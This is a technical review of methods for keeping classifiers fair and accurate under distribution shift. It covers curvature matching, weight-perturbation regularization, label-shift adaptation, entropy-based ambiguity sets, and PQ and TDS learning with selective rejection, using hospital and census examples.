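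STABLE's results on accuracy were mixed. On COMPAS, it traded off accuracy and fairness better than two standard fair classifiers. On Adult, the accuracy of all methods was within half a percentage point for equal opportunity, but for demographic parity STABLE lost more accuracy than the others when the permitted gap was small.

Taturyan and colleagues tested STABLE on real population differences, using US census data. They trained models on data from California and applied them to 11 other states with different racial compositions. STABLE's positive rate was the closest to the target in every state, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of the other methods. The two standard fair classifiers fell below the target in states with a larger share of white residents. STABLE's rate also varied somewhat, because people of the same race differ from one state to another.

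## How do methods without an ambiguity set work, and what do they assume?

STABLE and the DRO methods prepare for deployment distributions that the developer has described in advance, but a few methods need no such description. A survey by Barrainkua and colleagues lists two that, according to them, make no assumptions about the unknown deployment environment. One matches the curvature of the loss across groups. The other estimates how common the positive label is in each group and chooses a classifier based on those estimates. A later method limits how much the predictions change when the model's weights change.

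If every deployment distribution is possible, no method without an ambiguity set can give a useful worst-case guarantee. So if a model that never abstains still performs well in deployment, the shift must have been limited in some way, even if nobody stated the limit.

### Matching curvature

Fairness training usually equalizes the groups' losses on the source data. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Robust is Your Fairness?* that these losses may rise at different rates when the data change. Suppose majority and minority patients both have a loss of 0.2, and moving a patient's test result by $\delta$ changes the loss to $0.2 + c\delta^2/2$, where the curvature $c$ is 1 for the majority and 9 for the minority. If every result moves by 0.3, the majority's loss rises to 0.245 and the minority's to 0.605.

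Their method, curvature matching (CUMA), trains a network whose first layers feed two outputs. One output predicts the label and the other tries to predict the patient's group. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{curvature}}$$

over the shared layers and the label output, while the group output learns to predict the group as well as it can. The second term is adversarial debiasing, an older fairness method that pushes the shared layers to discard information about the group. The third term is new, and CUMA calculates it in two steps:

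1. Estimate each example's curvature by comparing the gradient of its loss at two nearby points, $\|\nabla_\theta \ell(x + hv) - \nabla_\theta \ell(x)\|/h$, where $v$ is a direction in which the loss should bend sharply.
2. Compare the two groups' distributions of curvature using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups. It is zero when the distributions are the same.

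It is unclear which kind of curvature the method matches. Wang and colleagues define curvature with respect to the network's weights, but their formula moves the input $x$ in a direction that has one component for every weight.

The third term also rewards equal curvature, even when it is high. If $c$ were 9 for both groups, the penalty would be zero and both losses would rise to 0.605. Curvature also accounts for only part of the change in loss. If the minority's loss also had a slope of 1 where the majority's was flat, then moving every result by 0.1 would create a gap of 0.1 from the slope and only 0.04 from the curvature.

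The main test used pre-1996 census records to predict income, with sex as the protected attribute, then applied the models to records from 2014 and 2015. The equalized odds gap in the table is the sum of the differences in the two error rates, in percentage points. LAFTR is a variant of adversarial debiasing.

| Method | Accuracy, before 1996 | Gap, before 1996 | Gap, 2014 | Gap, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
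| Ordinary training | 86.11% | 15.45 | 14.28 | 14.65 |
| LAFTR | 85.97% | 11.96 | 13.95 | 14.80 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 85.17% | 5.92 | 8.25 | 12.35 or 10.16 |
| CUMA | 85.30% | 4.77 | 6.33 | 8.20 |

Wang and colleagues give two different values for adversarial debiasing's gap in 2015. If the first is correct, the gap more than doubled, from 5.92 to 12.35, while CUMA's rose from 4.77 to 8.20. But they also state that CUMA's gap was 1.96 points smaller in 2015, which fits the second value. If the second is correct, both gaps grew by 72%, and more than half of CUMA's lead existed before the shift.

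A test on portraits gives better evidence. The networks learned to tell men from women using 10,000 pictures of young people, and the protected attribute was whether an annotator had labelled the person "chubby". On similar pictures, LAFTR and CUMA had almost the same gap (31.02 and 31.52). The gaps rose to 35.88 for LAFTR and 33.26 for CUMA on pictures of older people, and to 37.46 and 33.12 on heavily compressed pictures. Both methods improved fairness but were five to six points less accurate than ordinary training.

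Wang and colleagues report accuracy only on the unshifted test sets. Since the method equalizes fragility without necessarily reducing it, the models could have stayed fairer after the shift while becoming less accurate for everyone.

### Perturbing the weights

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from a bound on demographic parity. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the model's prediction and $\Delta$ the difference between the two groups' average predictions. Then

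$$\Delta_{\text{deployment}} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{source}} + \sum_{g} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}[f_\theta \mid G=g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[f_\theta \mid G=g] \,\big|$$

For example, both groups might have an average predicted risk of 30% at the old hospital. If the majority's average rises to 32% at the new hospital and the minority's falls to 25%, the gap there can be at most 2 + 5 = 7 points, which is also the actual gap.

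The developer can't calculate the sum without deployment data. Robust fairness regularization (RFR) replaces each term with the most that the group's average prediction can rise on the source data when the weights move by up to $\rho$:

$$R_g = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[f_{\theta+\epsilon}(X) - f_\theta(X) \mid G=g\big]$$

Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda(\Delta_{\text{source}} + R_0 + R_1)$. Finding the worst $\epsilon$ exactly would be slow, so RFR approximates it from the gradient. With this approximation, each update takes two forward and two backward passes.

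Jiang and colleagues justify the replacement in two steps. First, as with Wasserstein distance, moving the source patients' data in the right way can produce any deployment distribution. Second, they prove that for any such movement of the data, some change of the weights gives the same average loss on the unmoved data. They conclude that a model in a flat region, where small changes of the weights hardly affect the loss, will be robust to distribution shift.

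The tests of RFR used artificial shifts, made by sampling the source data unevenly, and real shifts between years and states. Each cell gives accuracy on the deployment data and the demographic parity gap between men and women in percentage points. The first two columns use the Adult census records, and the last two use newer census data to predict income.

| Method | Adult, mild shift | Adult, strong shift | 2016 to 2018 | Michigan to California |
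|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.09% / 15.11 | 82.07% / 15.23 | 77.75% / 3.26 | 75.62% / 5.22 |
| Penalty on the source gap | 80.60% / 3.79 | 80.62% / 3.72 | 77.74% / 2.09 | 75.52% / 2.88 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 78.80% / 0.83 | 78.97% / 1.28 | 75.94% / 2.41 | 73.38% / 1.04 |
| RFR | 78.84% / 0.44 | 80.15% / 1.75 | 77.49% / 1.36 | 74.63% / 1.35 |

Under the mild shift on Adult, RFR reduced the gap from 15.11 points to 0.44 and lowered accuracy from 82.09% to 78.84%. Adversarial debiasing, which does not account for shift, came close to both results. It had a smaller gap than RFR under the strong shift and the shift between Michigan and California, but its accuracy was over a point lower in both cases. RFR's clearest success was under the shift between 2016 and 2018, where it had the smallest gap and lost only about a quarter of a point of accuracy.

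The artificial shifts were a weak test of robustness, because the ordinary network and the network with a plain fairness penalty each had almost the same gap under both. RFR's advantage on Adult may therefore come from enforcing fairness more strongly in general. Jiang and colleagues say that the method works best under mild shifts because the gradient approximation is accurate only for small changes in the weights.

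### A radius in another place

RFR's radius, $\rho$, limits changes to the weights, whereas DRO limits changes to the distribution. The theorem that links the two proves that a matching change in the weights exists, but not that it is small enough to fit inside the radius.

A model with two weights shows the difficulty. Let a patient's risk score be $b + wx$, where $x$ is 1 if the patient takes a new drug and 0 otherwise. No source patient takes it, so training leaves $w$ at its starting value, say 0.5. At the new hospital everyone takes the drug, and the average score is 0.5 higher. Raising $b$ by 0.5 increases the source patients' average score by the same amount, as the theorem guarantees, but the ball contains this change only if $\rho$ is at least 0.5.

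The penalty also doesn't constrain $w$. Since $x$ is zero for every source patient, a group's average score can rise by at most $\rho$, regardless of $w$. In any model with a linear score, $R_g$ depends only on $\rho$ and the group's average features, so minimizing it changes nothing. In a neural network the penalty does depend on the weights, but a developer still can't work out how different a hospital's patients may be for a given radius, such as 0.1.

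Another problem with flatness is that it depends on which weights a network uses to make its predictions, as well as on the predictions themselves. This affects CUMA too if its curvature concerns the weights. For example, a network that predicts $a \cdot \max(0, bx)$ gives every patient the same prediction with weights $a = 1, b = 1$ as with $a = 0.1, b = 10$, so the two versions are equally robust to any shift. But for a patient with $x = 1$, raising $a$ by 0.01 changes the prediction by 0.01 in the first version and by 0.1 in the second.

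Ordinary training rarely produces weights this lopsided, so flat models may still tend to be robust in practice. Wang and colleagues base their method on earlier work that found a correlation between flatness and robustness, and they report that curvature was often much higher for the minority in their own experiments. These findings come from certain networks and shifts, so they don't guarantee that a flat model will be robust at a new hospital.

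### Choosing a classifier by label frequency

The third method deals with label shift. Biswas and Mukherjee (2021), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, allow the frequency of the positive label to change by a different amount in each group. Their algorithm, CAPE, trains ten classifiers for each group, on samples of the training data in which 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of people have the positive label. At deployment it

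1. takes a batch of unlabelled cases and splits it by group;
2. estimates the share of positive labels in each group;
3. runs all ten of the group's classifiers on the batch, and keeps the one whose share of positive predictions is closest to the estimate.

The estimate in step 2 is possible because a classifier's error rates stay the same under label shift. If $p$ is the true share of sick patients and $p'$ the share that a classifier flags, then $p' = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Solving for $p$ gives

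$$p = \frac{p' - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For example, if a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 26% of the batch, then 20% of the batch is sick. CAPE uses a version of this formula with average predicted probabilities, which varies less on small samples. The weaker the classifier, the more the division magnifies errors. With rates of 60% and 40%, a two-point error in $p'$ becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

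CAPE is designed to achieve proportional equality, a fairness measure under which the ratio of two groups' positive rates should match the ratio of their true label frequencies. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other are sick, the model should flag twice as large a share of the first. Biswas and Mukherjee prove that the share CAPE flags in a group is within $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + 0.05$ of the true share, where $\delta_1$ bounds the error of the estimate, $\delta_2$ bounds how far each classifier's positive rate is from the rate it was trained for, and 0.05 is half the spacing between the ten frequencies. The guarantee does not cover which people are flagged, so if 20 of 100 patients are sick and the model flags 20 healthy ones, the shares still match perfectly.

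CAPE worked as intended on simulated data that met the assumption exactly. Half of each group had the positive label in training, and in one test this changed to 20% in one group and 80% in the other, so the correct ratio of positive rates was 4. CAPE's ratio was off by 0.2, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary classifier. CAPE was also three to four percentage points more accurate in each group.

The test on COMPAS is harder to interpret. The models were trained on defendants screened in 2013 and tested on those screened in 2014. The share of reoffenders in the data rose from 32.7% to 63.6% among white defendants and from 48.6% to 70.6% among Black defendants. CAPE estimated the 2014 rates at 59.2% and 64.4%, much closer to the actual rates than the 2013 rates were. The two groups' false negative rates differed by 2.7 percentage points with CAPE and by 28.9 with an ordinary classifier.

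Biswas and Mukherjee report on a poster that CAPE was 64% accurate for white defendants and 69% accurate for Black defendants. The ordinary classifier was 55% and 68% accurate. But predicting that everyone would reoffend would have been 63.6% and 70.6% accurate, with no difference between the groups in either error rate. CAPE's advantage over that rule is that it predicts roughly the right number of reoffenders, which is the quantity it selects for.

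CAPE needs a batch of deployment cases with everyone's group recorded, so it is an adaptive method by the survey's own definition. It also assumes label shift, and no one can check that assumption from a batch without labels. Suppose 20% of patients at a new hospital are sick, as before, but healthy patients there are older and the classifier flags 20% of them instead of 10%. It now flags 34% of the batch, and the formula gives a disease frequency of 30%. CAPE would switch to a classifier that flags more patients, although the disease is no more common. Biswas and Mukherjee acknowledge that the changes in their real data may not have been label shift alone.

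### What follows if label shift holds

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out the consequences of the same assumption for standard fairness measures. Equalized odds carries over exactly, but demographic parity almost never does. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ with the positive label, the group's positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}_g + \pi_g\,(\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g)$$

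A model therefore satisfies demographic parity both before and after a shift only if the change in $\pi_g$, multiplied by $\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g$, is the same in both groups. Apart from this coincidence, only a model that can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones keeps demographic parity.

This limits RFR, which produces one fixed model and aims for demographic parity. Suppose the disease becomes 30 percentage points more common in the minority and doesn't change in the majority. A model that started with no gap then has a gap of $0.3 \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$, using the minority's rates. To keep the gap below 0.05, the difference between the two rates must be less than 0.17, whatever penalty is put on the weights. A model that flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones has a difference of 0.8.

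CUMA aims for equalized odds, which label shift does not affect, so it can help only when something else changes. In the census test, adversarial debiasing's equalized odds gap grew by at least four points between the old records and those from 2015. Unless this was chance variation in the test samples, the distribution of the model's inputs must have changed among people with the same sex and income level, and CAPE's assumption would have failed on these data.

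For users who must have demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose adjusting a trained model with unlabelled deployment data. Their method estimates the label frequency in each group, as CAPE does, and then corrects each patient's predicted risk. It multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 63% if the disease frequency in the patient's group rises from 20% to 50%. The method then tries many possible positive rates. For each, it finds the threshold in every group that produces that rate, and it keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error. Estimating the error takes no new labels, because the true and false positive rates are known from the source data.

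In a simulation, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it also lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0% and raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to 0.152. On the Adult dataset, with 15% of one group and 40% of the other having high incomes at deployment, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan created these shifts by resampling, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

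Setting the thresholds without correcting the risks worked almost as well in the simulation, with a gap of 0.023 and the same accuracy. The correction doesn't change the order of patients within each group, so at any positive rate the model flags the same people with or without it. The developer can also count the positive rates directly in the deployment batch. Demographic parity at a known hospital therefore requires a batch of patients with recorded groups, but no assumption about the type of shift. In the simulation, getting the gap below 0.05 took about 500 patients per group. The developer needs to assume label shift only to estimate how accurate the result will be.

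### Assuming only that deployment is diverse

Assuming that the deployment distribution is varied might be weaker than assuming that it is close to the source. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, assume that all cases come from a known, bounded domain and that each input has one correct label, which never changes. They consider every distribution $Q$ whose entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the domain, is within $\gamma$ of the maximum, which is the entropy of the uniform distribution $U$.

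This is an ambiguity set after all. The difference in entropy is a KL divergence,

$$H(U) - H(Q) = \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, U)$$

so the set is a KL ball of radius $\gamma$ around the uniform distribution, where ordinary KL DRO uses a ball around the training data. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to DRO. Their condition is weaker in that the new hospital's patients may be very different from the old hospital's. It is stricter about specialized hospitals. If the domain is ages 0 to 100, a hospital whose patients are spread evenly between 80 and 90 is in the set only if $\gamma$ is at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

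Moving the centre changes how a developer should train. Suppose 1% of source patients are over 80, an age range that covers 20% of the domain. A classifier can be wrong about all of them and still have an error of only 1% on the source, whereas an error of 1% under the uniform distribution limits its mistakes to 1% of the domain. Loukas and colleagues prove that if a developer can reach the same error, below one half, on any training distribution, then training on the uniform one gives the best worst case for every $\gamma$, so the developer does not have to choose a radius before training.

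The guarantee still depends on the radius $\gamma$. If a classifier's errors fill a share $e$ of the domain, the uniform distribution over those errors has entropy $\log(1/e)$ below the maximum. The worst-case error is therefore 1 once $\gamma$ reaches $\log(1/e)$, which is 4.6 for an error of 1%. The $\gamma$ needed to cover a narrower population grows quickly with the number of features. To cover patients who fill only half the range of each of ten features, $\gamma$ must be at least 6.9, and $e$ must then be below 0.1% for the result to guarantee anything.

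Real data are rarely uniform, so Loukas and colleagues estimate how densely the training examples fill each part of the domain and give examples in sparse parts more weight, up to a cap. On photographs from wildlife cameras that were absent from training, the best version of the method raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over species, from 31.0 to 35.5, and the basic version raised it to 31.5. In predicting wealth from satellite images of unseen countries, the best version only matched ERM and the basic version did worse. Many of those images lay outside the domain that the training data covered. On several other data sets, the density estimates were too poor for the weights to help much.

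They also suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model so that its weights stay close to their starting values. Their theorem bounds the worst-case error of a randomly chosen model by $r + 2\delta$, where $r$ is the training error and $\delta$ measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution over models from one that guesses every label equally often. With two labels, that starting distribution has an error of 50% on any data, and reducing the training error to $r$ requires $\delta$ to be at least $1 - 2r$. The bound is then at least $2 - 3r$, which is never below 50%, so it can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

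The idea had some effect in an experiment with coloured digits. Colour predicts the label in the training data but usually indicates the wrong label in the hardest test set, where ERM scored 10.0%. Combining the density weights with a rule that selects models by how little their weights have moved raised accuracy to 37.0%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Results varied widely between runs.

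## What can be guaranteed if the model may decline to answer?

The methods described so far produce a model that answers for every patient. No useful guarantee for such a model can cover every deployment distribution, even if the rule linking inputs to labels never changes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues give two reasons in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020).

Deployment inputs may lie far from all the training data. Suppose the training patients are all under 80, and two rules fit their records equally well but give opposite labels to everyone over 80. At a hospital where all patients are over 80, any prediction is wrong under one of the rules, and the records don't determine which rule is true.

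The other reason is that errors can repeat. A classifier that is wrong about one source patient in a thousand is wrong about everyone at a hospital whose patients all resemble that one. Spammers can cause this on purpose by sending an image filter many variations of a picture it missed. It can also happen naturally, as when COVID-19 produced many similar lung scans of a kind that no earlier training set contained.

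Earlier theorists reached similar conclusions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, note that success depends on similarities between the training and deployment distributions, and study which assumptions about the two are needed. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

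A selective classifier can avoid such errors by declining to predict for some patients, whom a doctor then assesses without it.

### Limiting errors and rejections together

A model that rejects everyone makes no errors, so a guarantee also has to limit rejections. It can't limit them at the new hospital, because rejecting nearly everyone may be the right response to a hospital full of 90-year-olds. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, therefore limits errors under the deployment distribution $Q$ and rejections under the source distribution $P$. If $h$ is the classifier, $S$ the set of inputs it accepts and $f$ the true labelling rule, a PQ learner must with high probability achieve

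$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[h(x) \ne f(x) \text{ and } x \in S\big] + \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[x \notin S\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for every $P$ and $Q$ and every $f$ in a stated class, such as the linear classifiers. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$.

The error rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all deployment patients, including those the model rejects. If a model rejects 90% of patients and has a 1% error rate, it is wrong on 10% of the patients it accepts.

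The rejection rate at the new hospital is at most the rejection rate on the source plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If no kind of patient is more than $\Lambda$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the rejection rate under $Q$ is also at most $\Lambda$ times the rate under $P$, which is often a tighter bound. Suppose a model rejects 1% of source patients, and the minority's share grows from 10% to 50% while the distribution of patients within each group stays the same. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the first bound is 41%. The second bound is 5%, because minority patients are five times as common as before.

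### Learning an interval

Suppose patients are sick exactly when a test result lies in some unknown interval. The sick patients in the training data have results from 4 to 6, and the nearest healthy ones have results of 3 and 7.5, so the interval must begin between 3 and 4 and end between 6 and 7.5. If a model rejects results in these two gaps, predicts "sick" from 4 to 6, and predicts "healthy" elsewhere, it can't make an error at any hospital. It also rejects few source patients, because no training patient fell into either gap.

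If no training patient is sick, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training results. Rejecting every gap would mean rejecting almost everyone, even at the original hospital. With unlabelled results from the new hospital, the model can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than $k$ of them and predict "healthy" elsewhere. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the model makes no errors on these patients if it rejects that gap and at most $k$ errors if it doesn't.

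With 10,000 training patients, 10,000 new patients and $k = 100$, the error rate is at most 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 new patients each, and a typical gap contains one ten-thousandth of the source population, so the model rejects about 1% of source patients, or around 6% if the rejected gaps are the most populous. A smaller $k$ would allow fewer errors but cause more rejections.

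### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, does the same for any class of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled source data in the ordinary way.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most deployment examples not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment batch, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

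Step 2 can be solved as an ordinary training problem. The program builds a data set that contains each of the $n$ training examples $n + 1$ times with the label $h$ gives it, and each remaining deployment example once with the opposite of the label $h$ gives it. The classifier with the fewest errors on this data set solves step 2.

The true rule $f$ fits the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If $h$ is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, counting only the patients still accepted, then $f$ disagrees with $h$ on those same patients and the algorithm continues. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and no round rejects a training example. A rejection region that is defined by so few classifiers and contains none of the $n$ training examples is unlikely to contain many future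 source patients, so rejections stay rare on the source.

The rejection rate on the source is then at most of order $d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals and 11 for linear classifiers with ten features. Choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ balances errors and rejections. More exactly, with probability $1 - \delta$ the rejection rate under $P$ is at most $\varepsilon^*$ and the error rate under $Q$ at most $2\varepsilon^*$, where

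$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}$$

These bounds require a lot of data to be useful. For a linear classifier with ten features, a million labelled and a million unlabelled records, the bounds at 95% confidence are 3.6% for rejections and 7.2% for errors. With 10,000 of each, they rise to 30% and 60%, which is too high for a hospital.

Without a shift, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled data from the new hospital. They also prove a version of the guarantee that holds against an adversary who sees $h$ and then replaces any of the deployment examples.

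They tested a simplified relative of Rejectron on handwritten letters. It trains one model to distinguish source images from deployment images and rejects images that clearly come from deployment. The source data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. There were two test sets, and half of each was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half was capitals in one set and near-copies of eight misclassified images in the other. With a suitable rejection threshold, the method made few errors on both test sets while rejecting few source images.

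SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, misclassified 0.8% of the images it accepted from the set with capitals. But it rejected only 24% of the set with repeated errors, barely more than the 21% it rejected on the source. Because it doesn't use the deployment batch, it can't detect that the same image appears repeatedly.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, such as a doctor's hourly adjustments to a treatment. Its policy stops as soon as a small set of other policies that fit the training data disagree on the next action. Running Rejectron separately at each step would require an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps. The new method avoids this growth if the total loss over a sequence stays bounded.

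### When no classifier is perfect

The results so far assume that the class contains the true rule. Suppose instead that its best classifier is wrong about up to a fraction $\eta$ of patients under both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee an error rate and a rejection rate both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. If $\eta$ is 2%, this limit is 5%. Rejectron nearly achieves a rate of order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

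For certain source distributions, such as the Gaussian, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a sharper bound. If the learner may reject a fraction $\beta$ of source patients, its error rate under $Q$ is at most

$$e_Q + \frac{e_P + e_{\min}}{\beta} + \varepsilon$$

where $e_P$ and $e_Q$ are the source and deployment errors of the classifier with the lowest sum of the two, and $e_{\min}$ is the lowest source error in the class. If all three are 1%, allowing 10% rejections gives a bound of about 21%, and allowing 20% gives about 11%.

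### Accepting or rejecting a whole hospital

Rejectron needs a program that finds the best classifier for any labelled data set, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the deployment data as a whole. In this model, called TDS learning, if the learner accepts the deployment batch, its classifier must with high probability have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on that batch. The learner must also accept with high probability if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs.

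Their general method compares moments, which are the averages of products of up to $k$ features. If any moment of the deployment batch is far from its source value, the learner rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction.

This works for rules that fit between two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it. The squared gap between the polynomials must be small on average on the source. Because the squared gap is a polynomial, its average is also small at the new hospital if the moments there match those of the source. The source has to be a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. For some classes, including convex sets, certifying a classifier in this way takes far longer than learning one without a shift.

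Matching moments is also too strict. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and one new patient in 10,000 has a value of 1,000. The mean square rises to about 101, so the learner rejects the whole hospital.

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove such patients instead. They require only that the average square of every low-degree polynomial stay within a fixed multiple of its source value. If some polynomial violates this, the region where its values are largest consists almost entirely of outliers. The algorithm rejects that region and checks again. This gives a TDS learner that tolerates a total variation distance of order $\varepsilon$. The same filter also gives a PQ learner, because it rejects individual patients. For linear classifiers and Gaussian source data, it was the first PQ learner whose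 running time doesn't grow exponentially with a power of the number of features.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues run a similar filter separately on the patients predicted sick and those predicted healthy. This lets them use polynomials with a small average gap instead of a small average squared gap. Many more rules have such polynomials at low degree, including rules that list many alternatives, such as "fever and low blood pressure, or high lactate". For these rules, if the features are independent yes-or-no answers, with yes and no equally likely, the exponent in the running time now grows with the square of the logarithm of the rule's size instead of roughly the square root of the size.

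### Equivalence, hardness and label queries

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting a whole hospital is no easier than choosing which patients to reject, if the learner has to work for every source distribution. They turn any such TDS learner into a PQ learner with a moderate amount of extra computation.

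Suppose a TDS learner accepts batches of 1,000 source patients but rejects batches of 1,000 new ones. If we replace the source patients with new ones one at a time, the chance of acceptance must fall at some step. At that step, the learner's decision depends slightly on where a single patient came from, so it can serve as a weak test of whether a patient is from the source or new. The algorithm uses many such tests to divide patients into regions. It declines to answer in regions with almost no source patients, uses the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the learner accepts, and can give any answer in regions with almost no new patients.

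The equivalence means that known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) linked PQ learning to an older problem called reliable learning. A fast TDS learner for linear classifiers that works for every source distribution would therefore also solve problems that theorists have been unable to solve for decades. So fast algorithms probably need an assumption about the source distribution, even though they need none about the deployment inputs.

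Label queries, which let the learner ask for the true label of any input it makes up, offer a way around this. With them, the 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues gives a fast PQ learner for linear classifiers that works under any two distributions. The learner uses the queries to locate the boundary between the labels accurately, and the model accepts only inputs far enough from that boundary. The learner then rescales the remaining source data and repeats these steps until few source patients are left. With high probability every accepted prediction is correct, and the learner needs no deployment data. But a made-up input may describe a patient who could not exist, and no doctor can supply a true diagnosis for such a patient.

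### What the guarantees require

PQ and TDS learning allow any covariate shift, but the labelling rule has to stay the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, as in the Houston evaluation, its patients' inputs may look exactly as before, so the model accepts them and mislabels some of them. The bounds for imperfect classifiers cover this case but don't prevent the errors. If the new definition changes the label of 10% of otherwise unchanged patients, every classifier's source and deployment errors add up to at least 10%. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that the error guarantee of any TDS learner has to grow in proportion to the lowest sum any classifier can achieve.

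Except for the version with label queries, these methods also need unlabelled records from the new hospital, so they are adaptive in the sense of Barrainkua and colleagues. The deployment distribution can be unknown when the hospital trains its classifier, but not when the algorithm decides whom to reject. For the version with an adversary, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled samples must both be of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. A newly opened hospital could still apply the method after some months and review its earlier predictions.

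### Who gets rejected

A low overall rejection rate can hide a high rate in one group. If a minority makes up 1% of source patients, a model can reject all of them and still meet a 1% limit on rejections. The same model would reject half of the patients at a hospital where that minority makes up half of the patients.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where training data underrepresent some groups. Their example is commercial software that infers gender from photographs and is often wrong about people with dark skin. They recommend collecting more diverse data, or not using machine learning at all. Abstaining might spare these groups harmful errors, but it could also withhold correct predictions from them and give developers an excuse not to collect better data.

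Most of the evidence on how abstention affects different groups comes from a simpler form of it, in which a model declines whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this form on five data sets with spurious correlations in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On all five, average accuracy on the cases the model answered rose as it abstained more often. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

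Abstention can lower a model's accuracy on a group, because the model may be more confident when it is wrong about that group than when it is right. The margin is the model's confidence in its answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the majority and at −0.5 for the minority. If the model always answers, it is right about 84% of the majority and 31% of the minority. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, its accuracy on the cases it answers is 96% for the majority and 18% for the minority. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margin distributions of a common type, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

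They also trained models with Group DRO, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any abstention. Abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five data sets. Group DRO requires group labels in training, and the comparison covers accuracy on accepted cases but not how often the model abstains on each group.

Results from other tests are less consistent. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining on uncertain cases clearly reduced the error rate, but it affected equalized odds and demographic parity about as unpredictably as abstaining at random did. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) proposes rejecting both uncertain predictions and those that look unfair, and reports smaller differences in error rates between groups on recidivism data from Wisconsin.

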